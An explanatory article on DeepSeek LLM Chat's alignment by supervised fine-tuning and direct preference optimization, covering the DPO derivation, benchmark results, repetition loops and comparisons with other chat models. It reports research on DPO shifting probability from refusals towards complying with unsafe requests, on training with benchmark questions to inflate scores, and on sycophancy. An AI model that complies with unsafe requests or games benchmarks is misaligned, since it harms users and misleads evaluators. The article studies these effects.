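# How DeepSeek LLM Chat was aligned: supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization

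## The model and its two training stages

DeepSeek LLM is a pair of language models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 67 billion, that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2023. Both work in English and Chinese, and both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. Each size comes in a base version and a chat version. The base model only continues text, because DeepSeek trained it only to predict what comes next. To make the chat version, DeepSeek trained the base model further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This further training, called alignment, had two stages, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then direct preference optimization (DPO).

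DeepSeek (2023) says in its code repository notes that the pre-training corpus contained 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web text, mathematics, code and books. DeepSeek uploaded the 67B chat weights to the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 November 2023, the same day it opened the code repository. The technical report followed in January 2024. Mohanty (2025), in *The DeepSeek Series*, an overview of the company's papers, summarizes the report's training recipe as SFT followed by DPO. This account relies on DeepSeek's repository notes and work by others, not on the report itself.

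### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT uses example prompts paired with the answers the model should give, in this case about 1.5 million of them. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, as Liu, Fang and colleagues set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025):

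$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ everything before that token. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the usual name for a model when the interest is in which answers it gives. SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this loss smaller:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

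If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.609 to the loss. At 0.5, it adds 0.693. So lowering the loss means raising the probability of each token in the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The main difference is that developers mask the prompt, so the loss covers only the answer and the model isn't trained to predict what users type. Lambert also puts the typical learning rate, which scales each parameter update, one to two orders of magnitude below that of pre-training. DeepSeek's figures are consistent with this. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), the company's paper on a different architecture, reports fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, while the repository notes give 0.00042 for pre-training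 the 7B model.

The *DeepSeekMoE* fine-tuning ran for eight epochs, or full passes through its 1.4 million training examples.

The effect of SFT is easiest to see in a small model. Lambert describes a teaching exercise that fine-tunes a base model with 1 billion parameters on a small set of example answers. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers that separate the speakers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops. SFT teaches the model when to stop as well as what to say. DeepSeek's chat format ends each assistant turn with a special marker, and ordinary SFT trains a model to predict such a marker like any other token.

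In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example contains one answer to imitate, and the loss is computed token by token. The data includes no worse answer to compare it with. The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), adds this information by training on comparisons between two complete answers.

### From preferences to a loss function

Each training example for DPO contains a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Before DPO, developers usually used such data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first trained a separate reward model to score answers, then had the language model write answers and adjusted it towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single loss function could replace both steps.

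Their derivation starts from an assumption about how people choose. Every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and people pick the higher-scoring answer more often, though not every time. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two rewards into a probability:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

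The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards does not change it, and the whole method relies on this fact.

Given such rewards, RLHF looks for a policy that scores high without drifting far from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, usually the SFT model. For one prompt, the objective is

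$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term penalizes drift from the reference model. Its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the policy generates, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

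RLHF approaches this optimum by trial and adjustment, but the objective also has an exact solution. Dividing by $\beta$ and flipping the sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define the partition function, a sum over every answer the model could possibly write:

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

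Adding and subtracting $\log Z(x)$ inside the brackets gives

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big]-\log Z(x),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model's probabilities reweighted by reward.

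To see the effect of $\beta$, suppose there are only two answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and one has a reward 0.1 higher than the other. The best policy gives the better answer about 73% of the time with $\beta=0.1$, but only about 52% of the time with $\beta=1$, hardly more than the reference model's 50%.

As a recipe, $\pi^*$ is hard to use directly, since $Z(x)$ runs over every possible text and even a rough estimate is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve the equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

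$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[h^*(y)+\log Z(x)\big],\qquad h^*(y)=\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Apart from the factor $\beta$, the reward is now a log-ratio, $h^*(y)$, which measures how much more probable the best policy makes an answer than the reference model does, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so when this expression goes into it, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ turns $h^*$ into a log-ratio $h_\theta$ for that model. Taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded preferences then gives the DPO loss:

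$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, requiring rewards to take this log-ratio form does not rule any out. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they lead to the same preferences and the same best policy, and every family of such rewards includes one in the log-ratio form.

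Each DPO training step uses four log-probabilities per preference pair, one for each answer under the model being trained and one for each under the reference model. The model generates no new answers during training. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its two log-probabilities in advance. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use.

The evidence for DPO was fairly small in scale when DeepSeek adopted it. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of DeepSeek's larger model. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the standard reinforcement learning method.

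### A worked example

This example uses $\beta=0.1$, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, and invented numbers for a single pair of answers. The reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −45 and the rejected one −48. For an answer of thirty tokens, −45 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.22 per token. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin (the quantity inside $\sigma$) are initially zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5=0.693$.

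If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer to −42 and lowers that of the rejected one to −50, the log-ratios are +3 and −2, the margin is $0.1\times(3-(-2))=0.5$, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$.

Suppose the log-probabilities of the two answers end up at −47 and −55 instead. The log-ratios are then −2 and −7, so the margin is still $0.1\times(-2-(-7))=0.5$ and the loss is still 0.474.

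| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −45 | −48 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred answer rises | −42 | −50 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both answers fall | −47 | −55 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

The two outcomes are equally good by DPO's measure, even though the preferred answer became about twenty times more likely in the first and fell to less than a seventh of its original probability in the second.

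This can happen even though a single training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The two answers share the model's parameters, and often much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one can also lower that of the other. (The push is strongest where the model ranks the pair wrongly. Here its weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.38 when the margin reaches 0.5.) *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies the similarity of the two answers as an important factor, and in its experiments the average log-likelihood of both, measured over a test set, fell after DPO. Lambert describes the same pattern as common, with the likelihood of the rejected answer falling further.

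*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this drop in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so other answers become more likely. If those are paraphrases of the preferred answer, the shift is harmless. In the paper's experiments, however, probability moved from refusals that the training data favored to answers that complied with unsafe requests. The preference data offer little protection because an answer that never appears in them provides no preference signal, as *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. How much displacement matters in ordinary use is less clear, and Lambert says its exact impact is not well known.

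To find out whether it happened in DeepSeek LLM, one would compare the chat model immediately before and after the DPO stage. DeepSeek published intermediate checkpoints of its base models, but only one chat model per size.

### Which stages did the public chat weights go through?

It is unclear whether the released 67B chat model comes from before or after the DPO stage. Its weights are older than the report. A listing of the model's files from about a year after the release shows DeepSeek's original upload for all fourteen weight files, and the latest change to the repository is DeepSeek's edit to the description on 29 November 2023. The weights had therefore not been replaced by the time of the listing, so either DeepSeek had already run DPO by the day of release, or these weights never had it.

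In the model card, the short description that accompanies the download, DeepSeek describes the model as starting from the 67B base and "fine-tuned on extra instruction data". That phrase fits SFT, but it could also be loose shorthand for both stages, and the card doesn't mention DPO. The repository notes don't settle the question either. VentureBeat's *Meet DeepSeek Chat, China's latest ChatGPT rival with a 67B model*, published the week of the launch, repeated the card's phrase and added nothing about the method. Mohanty names both stages, but only in summarizing the January report, which leaves open whether the November download is the model the report describes.

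The dates are consistent with both readings. The DPO paper came out in May 2023, and Lambert dates the method's first popular use to that October, with a model called Zephyr, so DeepSeek would have been an early adopter.

*DeepSeekMoE*, which appeared in the same month as the report, offers a further hint. It includes a model called "DeepSeek Chat 7B" that DeepSeek trained with SFT alone. If this were the public 7B chat model, that would settle the question, at least for that size. Its score on one mathematics benchmark matches the one in the repository notes, but its scores on coding and several other tests differ by up to about three points, so it may well come from a separate training run done for the comparison in that paper.

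The public model went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but it is unclear whether it also went through DPO. The card's wording and the *DeepSeekMoE* model are weak evidence for SFT alone. The public model's behavior, good or bad, therefore cannot safely be attributed to DPO.

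## Several passes over the fine-tuning data: benchmark gains and repetition

DeepSeek trained on its roughly 1.5 million fine-tuning examples several times. It reported benchmark gains from this stage, but also responses that repeated the same text endlessly. The repository notes include detailed scores from before and after alignment, but mention repetition only in a list of limitations, without a rate or cause.

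### Scores before and after alignment

The largest gains were in mathematics and coding. The table gives DeepSeek's published scores for GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and two MMLU-style Chinese tests, C-Eval and CMMLU.

| Benchmark | Worked examples in the prompt (base / chat) | 7B base | 7B chat | 67B base | 67B chat |
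|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 / 0 | 17.4 | 62.6 | 63.4 | 84.1 |
| HumanEval | 0 / 0 | 26.2 | 48.2 | 42.7 | 73.8 |
| MMLU | 5 / 0 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| C-Eval | 5 / 0 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 65.2 |
| CMMLU | 5 / 0 | 47.2 | 49.7 | 70.8 | 67.8 |

The base and chat scores are not quite comparable, because on four of these tests DeepSeek put worked examples in the base models' prompts and gave the chat models none. This hardly weakens the GSM8K result, since the chat models did far better without examples than the base models did with eight solved problems before each question. The 67B model lost 0.2 points on MMLU and 3.0 on CMMLU, but the missing examples could account for both drops, so they are poor evidence that fine-tuning erased knowledge. HumanEval is the cleanest comparison because neither version got examples, and the 67B model gained 31.1 points on it.

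The notes don't separate the effects of SFT and DPO either, but *DeepSeekMoE* reports results for three base models that DeepSeek trained on the same examples with SFT alone. On GSM8K, DeepSeek 7B went from 17.4 to 62.6, the paper's own 16B model from 18.8 to 62.2, and Meta's Llama 2 7B from 15.5 to 63.4. So SFT can produce the whole gain in mathematics without DPO. Llama 2 reached a similar score even though another company had pre-trained it, which suggests that most of the gain came from the fine-tuning examples. In coding, by contrast, Llama 2 stayed about ten points behind DeepSeek 7B on HumanEval, although all three models gained around 20 points.

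Fine-tuning also lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short text. Without worked examples in the prompt, DeepSeek 7B fell from 75.4 to 71.0 and Llama 2 from 75.6 to 67.9.

The fine-tuning data included mathematics and code, so it may also have included problems very similar to the test questions. DeepSeek tried to address this by testing on fresh material. Human graders gave the 67B chat model a score of 65 on one such test, a Hungarian high-school exam with 33 problems. The notes have no base-model score from the text for comparison, so this score indicates how good the chat model was but not how much it had improved.

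### Adding 20 million multiple-choice questions

DeepSeek also tested how easily extra data can raise benchmark scores by adding 20 million Chinese multiple-choice questions from the web to the 7B chat model's training data. The model's C-Eval score rose from 47.0 to 71.3 and its CMMLU score from 49.7 to 73.8, both higher than the scores of DeepSeek's 67B chat model. Even its score on MMLU, which is in English, rose from 49.4 to 60.9.

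DeepSeek had removed duplicates of questions in the C-Eval validation set and the CMMLU test set, so exact copies probably don't explain the gains, though rephrased ones might have remained. But the model did no better on knowledge tests in other formats. DeepSeek concluded that the extra questions would cause overfitting to benchmarks and left them out of both pre-training and fine-tuning.

A smaller experiment in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) had a similar result. Training on MMLU's practice questions raised OpenLLaMA-3B's MMLU score from 26.5, barely above guessing, to 43.1. Its score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell from 69.6 to 58.9, although some other scores rose. A jump on a multiple-choice test after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of new knowledge. The MMLU scores of DeepSeek's released models stayed nearly flat, as one would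 expect if the company did leave such questions out.

### How many passes?

On the first pass through the data, every example is new to the model, so whatever lowers the loss will probably help with other prompts too. By the fourth or eighth pass, the model can also lower the loss by memorizing the exact wording of each answer. Suppose a training answer begins with "Yes" but could just as well begin with "Certainly". Each pass pushes the probability of "Yes" closer to 1. If a similar example outside the training set begins with "Certainly", that token adds 0.693 to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but 4.605 at a probability of 0.01. Because of this overfitting, the validation loss, which is measured on examples held back from training, can rise while the training loss is still falling.

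"Yes" is still a good way to begin an answer. A higher validation loss means that the model has become too sure of one wording, and its answers may or may not have become worse.

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that the validation loss of models with 150 million parameters rose after a certain number of epochs. Mixing general web text into the fine-tuning data lowered the loss. Fine-tuning without it would have needed up to 1.87 times as much data from the target subject to reach the same loss.

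In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) put the best number of epochs for larger models near two. They trained two 8B models on four business tasks, with 5,000 examples per task and separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs, and by eight it had risen by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. Yet task scores from evaluations built with the customers held steady or rose.

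Models fine-tuned for more epochs sometimes became worse at following other instructions. IFEval tests this ability with about 500 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as including a given word. Scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and task, and stayed flat when the fine-tuning task mainly involved extracting information. In one of the steep cases, Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before tuning, 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the task called "support", and 0.34 after eight.

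Short training also worked best in the coding experiments in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026). Validation loss was lowest after one or two epochs, depending on the benchmark, and a third epoch made results slightly worse.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained base models on long worked solutions (chains of thought, or "CoT") and compared using many examples once with using fewer examples many times, keeping the number of parameter updates fixed. With 51,200 updates, Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on three hard reasoning tests after one pass through 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600. They chose the learning rate to suit the single-pass run, which makes the gap harder to dismiss.

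Much of the difference came from models learning to finish their answers. Single-epoch models ended only 24% of their answers before the length limit, while 32-epoch models ended about 89%, and an unfinished answer can't contain a final result. Gains leveled off once the model had memorized its training examples. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, accuracy then fell from a peak of 29% with eight epochs to 12% with 128. The experiments did not establish a definite cause for the benefit of repetition. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which suggests that the model mostly learned how to carry a long argument through to its end.

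The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, more epochs raised the validation loss, while performance on the trained task mostly held up or improved. O'Neill and colleagues also found that new examples worked better than repeated ones. For the same total amount of training, 10,000 examples gave a loss 16% lower on average than 5,000 examples repeated twice as often. But they judged this mainly by validation loss, which Kopiczko and colleagues found misleading for reasoning. The studies also started from different kinds of model. A model that already scores 0.78 on IFEval can lose some of its ability to follow instructions, while a base model still has to learn to answer and stop. Kopiczko and colleagues found less forgetting with repetition, but they measured it with MMLU, which tests knowledge rather than instruction following.

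Like the models in the reasoning study, DeepSeek LLM started from a base model, but its data differs from that of both studies. Its 1.5 million varied examples are about 30 times the largest set in the reasoning study and 100 times the largest in the business study. The closest comparisons are the recipes for other models that Kopiczko and colleagues collected. Olmo 3 used two epochs on over 2 million examples, and DeepSeek's later model R1 used two to three. The eight epochs in *DeepSeekMoE* look high beside these. DeepSeek also kept the learning rate constant throughout that run. In a single test by O'Neill and colleagues, a model trained for eight epochs scored 0.15 on IFEval with a constant learning rate and 0.39 with a decaying one, so some of the damage from long training may come from the learning rate rather than the repeated data.

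### How a model gets stuck in a loop

Each sentence a language model generates becomes part of the context for what follows. Models learn in pre-training that text which has occurred once often occurs again, and they become good at copying it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that the probability of repeating a sequence grows with each repetition. If the chance of starting another copy is 90%, the probability of ten more copies in a row is about 35%. If the chance grows to 99%, that probability rises to about 90%. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, the repetition continues unless another token, such as the end marker, becomes the most probable.

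This explains why loops persist, but not why they start. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, blame imperfect learning. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the training data make progress with probability $1-p$ and go back over old ground with probability $p$. Going back is easy to learn. The right way forward depends on the problem, and a weak model may be unable to tell it from $n-1$ alternatives. The best such a model can do to lower its loss is to spread the probability evenly:

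$$\pi(\text{go back})=p,\qquad \pi(\text{each way forward})=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, going back has probability 0.3 and each of the five ways forward has probability 0.14. The training data move forward 70% of the time, but under greedy decoding the model goes back every time.

The same paper reports patterns in real models that fit this account. It counts an answer as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger teacher model whose solutions it had learned from, looped in 4%. Harder problems caused more loops in most models. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, removed most of the loops, but the small models' answers were still much longer than the teacher's. If this carries over to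 DeepSeek LLM, the 7B chat model should loop more than the 67B one.

Another explanation is that repetitive training text causes the repetition. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes experiments from 2023 in which models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. His own measurements suggest that the training text is not the only cause. He gave models two random tokens, had them generate greedily from only the last two tokens at each step, and counted how often they got stuck on a single token. Pythia-160M did so in 43% of cases and GPT-Neo-125M in 5%, though both had trained on the same dataset. However, two tokens is a very short context, and the effect vanished in most of the models he tested with sixteen.

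In one experiment, training DeepSeek's own 7B model many times on the same examples made its output less repetitive. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, trained the model for 20 epochs on only 2,000 short passages of fiction, until it had almost memorized them. They then had it continue opening passages from new texts, using greedy decoding. The share of distinct tokens in the last stretch of its output rose from 32.2% to 60.5%, compared with 73.8% in human writing. Human judges rated its long continuations at least as good as the original text 45% of the time, up from 17%. However, its perplexity on the opening passages, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 34 to 545.

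The model looped less even though it had become extremely sure of its next token. Confidence alone can't explain this, since sharpening the probabilities leaves the most probable token in first place and greedy output unchanged. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) attributes the effect to a change in which tokens rank highest. These results don't refute what DeepSeek saw, because they come from continuing stories after training on 2,000 passages, while DeepSeek trained its model to answer questions using 1.5 million instructions. But they do show that training for several epochs doesn't always lead to repetition, and that the content of the examples probably matters.

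More recent work has looked for signs of looping inside the network. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The team compared the first and last occurrence of the same token in answers that had fallen into endless repetition. Certain features rose sharply when the loop began and stayed high, while in normal answers they stayed near zero. Suppressing them reduced repetition, and amplifying them made normal answers loop, so the link is causal. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) finds traces of repetition in the early layers of models, mainly those that process images as well as text.

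The Qwen features can't just be switched off, because they are also active when a model repeats something for good reason, such as restating a question or listing the answer choices. The team instead used them to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers normally and one with the repetition features amplified, and training penalized the loop. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced repetition only modestly, because loops rarely occur during training. With the forced loops, repetition fell to a very low level in all three models tested, with mixed effects on other benchmarks.

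SFT has the same weakness because its data contain no loops marked as wrong. Better examples can still help. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), fine-tuning on 200 clean, long examples cut looping on one Chinese task from 20% of answers to none, whereas DPO with about as many pairs did not work.

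## The preference stage compared with other models of its time

Several developers adopted DPO within a few months of each other. In October 2023, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) described a 7B chat model that a Hugging Face team had trained with DPO. In November, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2 as the first stable use of DPO on a 70B model. DeepSeek uploaded its 67B chat model the same month. In January 2024, *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reported that the French company Mistral AI had used SFT and then DPO for Mixtral Instruct. Meta's chat models, described in *Llama 2* (2023), came out in July 2023 and used the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

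| Model | Parameters | SFT examples | Preference method | Source of preference data | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM Chat | 7B, 67B | about 1.5 million | DPO | | Weights |
| Tülu 2+DPO | 7B, 13B, 70B | 326,154 | DPO | GPT-4 ratings | Weights, data, code |
| Zephyr | 7B | about 200,000 | DPO | GPT-4 ratings | Weights, data, code |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7B, 13B, 70B | 27,540 | Reward models, rejection sampling, PPO | about 1.4 million human comparisons, plus public datasets | Weights |
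| Mixtral Instruct | 47B, of which 13B active per token | | DPO | | Weights |

DeepSeek used more than 50 times as many SFT examples as Meta. Meta had millions of examples from other sources, but got better results from a much smaller set that its own annotators wrote. Its staff compared 180 of these answers with the fine-tuned model's and found that the model's were often as good, so Meta moved its annotation effort to preference comparisons. Tunstall and colleagues began with 1.47 million dialogues, almost as many as DeepSeek. A model trained on all of them made capitalization errors and opened answers to simple questions with remarks about having no personal experiences, so they cut the set to about 200,000. These results don't show that DeepSeek's set was too large, because its examples included mathematics and code, which need more than a good conversational style.

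The preference data differed even more. Zephyr and Tülu 2 both used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with 64,000 prompts. Four language models had answered each prompt, and GPT-4 had rated the answers. Tunstall and colleagues used the best-rated answer as the preferred one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. So both models learned GPT-4's preferences from answers that other models had written.

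Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts and chose between two answers from versions of Llama 2 Chat. They worked in weekly batches so that the reward models could be updated as the chat model's answers changed. Meta then used two methods to raise the chat model's reward scores. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt and is trained on the one with the highest reward. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning method of the time, the model is updated in small steps as it generates answers.

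### What DPO added

Tunstall and colleagues tested whether the preference stage was necessary by training the same base model in four ways. MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, gave these results:

| Training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 |
| SFT | 6.64 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred answers | 6.19 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 |

Training the model further to imitate the preferred answers didn't help, but training it to compare them with rejected ones did. The advantage was less clear on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. SFT alone won 85.7% of comparisons and SFT with DPO won 86.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. The model without SFT never properly learned the chat format and would keep printing the markers that separate the speakers after it had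 answered a question.

DeepSeek made several passes over its fine-tuning data, whereas Zephyr did best with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. When Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse. The differences were small, at most about 0.3 points on MT-Bench, and results from a 7B model trained on 200,000 dialogues may not apply well to DeepSeek's 67B model.

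Tülu 2 is the most useful comparison, because Ivison and colleagues published its data and its scores before and after DPO at three sizes, the largest close to DeepSeek's. They used Zephyr's settings of three epochs and a learning rate of 0.0000005, which is a twentieth of the rate DeepSeek reported for fine-tuning in *DeepSeekMoE*. Each cell in the table gives the scores before and after DPO. The models had ten attempts at each HumanEval problem, so those scores are higher than they would be under the usual rules.

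| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (wins, %) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| TydiQA (multilingual) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| Change in length of AlpacaEval answers | +15% | +37% | +40% |

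DPO clearly changed how the models answered but had little effect on their knowledge. Even the drop in the 70B model's GSM8K score may be noise. All the GSM8K scores in the paper are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test set of 200 problems. If so, the model solved only three fewer problems after DPO.

The AlpacaEval gains probably overstate the improvement. GPT-4 rated the answers used to make the training pairs, and it also judged the benchmark. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 favors long answers and models trained on its own output, and DPO made Tülu 2's answers longer.

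Jiang and colleagues reproduce a December 2023 leaderboard that the research group LMSYS compiled from people's choices between anonymous models. Tülu 2+DPO 70B had a rating of 1110 and Llama 2 Chat 70B had 1077. A gap of 33 points means that people would prefer Tülu 2 about 55% of the time. Both models started from the same base, and Tülu 2 at least matched Llama 2 Chat with a much cheaper preference stage that used no human annotation. But their SFT data also differed, so the result can't be attributed to DPO alone.

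If DPO affected DeepSeek's models in the same way, it contributed little to their large gains in mathematics and coding. The *DeepSeekMoE* results are consistent with this.

### The drop on multilingual questions

TydiQA tests whether a model can answer questions in a range of languages using a passage that contains the answer. The 70B base model scored 62.6. SFT lowered the score to 53.6, and DPO then lowered it to 35.8, a drop about twice as large. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drops to the training data, which was mostly English at both stages, and suggest adding examples in other languages.

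Longer answers could be part of the explanation too. TydiQA scores an answer with F1, which combines two shares: how much of the model's answer matches the reference, and how much of the reference the model's answer covers. Suppose the reference is two words long. A model that gives exactly those two words scores 100. If it puts them in a ten-word sentence, the shares are 20% and 100%, and the score is

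$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.2\times 1}{0.2+1}\approx 0.33$$

or 33 on the same scale, although the answer is still correct. The pattern across sizes fits this account. The 7B model's AlpacaEval answers grew least and its TydiQA score fell by only 1.9 points, while the two larger models became much wordier and lost 13.5 and 17.8. With three models this is only a hint. Measuring the length of the TydiQA answers themselves would help to separate the two explanations.

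If all the preference pairs for a bilingual model like DeepSeek's are in English, training can change the model's Chinese answers without affecting the loss. Pairs in both languages would reduce this risk.

There is no evidence that DeepSeek's model had such a loss, but one could easily have occurred without showing in its published scores. C-Eval and CMMLU, the Chinese tests in DeepSeek's repository notes, are multiple-choice, like MMLU. Tülu 2's MMLU score rose slightly at 70B while its TydiQA score fell sharply. Steady multiple-choice scores are therefore weak evidence that a model still writes good answers in a language.

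### Does DPO cure repetition?

Whether DPO reduces repetition in practice depends on the pairs.

In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, Wang, Zou and Min (2025), who work at the Shenzhen company Sunline, report that they almost eliminated repetition in a language model used to explain the code of banking systems. A job that normally took 28 minutes could take up to 160 because the model kept repeating itself. They built preference pairs for three tasks. The preferred answer was correct, and the rejected one contained a rule, a method name or a closing statement 2, 4, 8 or 16 times in a row.

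| Task | Answers with repetition before DPO | After DPO | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing business rules | 13–30% | 0% | 30 |
| Listing method calls | 60% | 2% | 25 |
| Writing diagram code | 45% | 0% | 28 |

Training on long loops worked better than training on short ones. When the rejected answers contained only two repetitions, 5 to 8% of the model's answers still looped after training. The tests were small, and some of the percentages don't match a whole number of cases (2% of 25 is half a case), so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the drop in looping is too large to be chance. Beam search, which keeps several possible continuations open while the model writes, also removed the loops without further training, provided that it stopped as soon as it had enough finished answers.

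In *TD-DPO* (2026), Lai, Lai and colleagues found the opposite effect. They wanted models that talk with autistic children in therapy exercises to be less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with a child's wrong answer or follow the child off the subject. They fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on therapy dialogues and then ran DPO on 912 pairs of very short answers. The share of answers without sycophancy, as judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 58% to 87%. But the average answer grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and the rate of repeated four-token sequences rose from 0.98% to 4.13%. The DPO model also gave the end marker a much lower probability than the SFT model did at the point where a reference answer ended.

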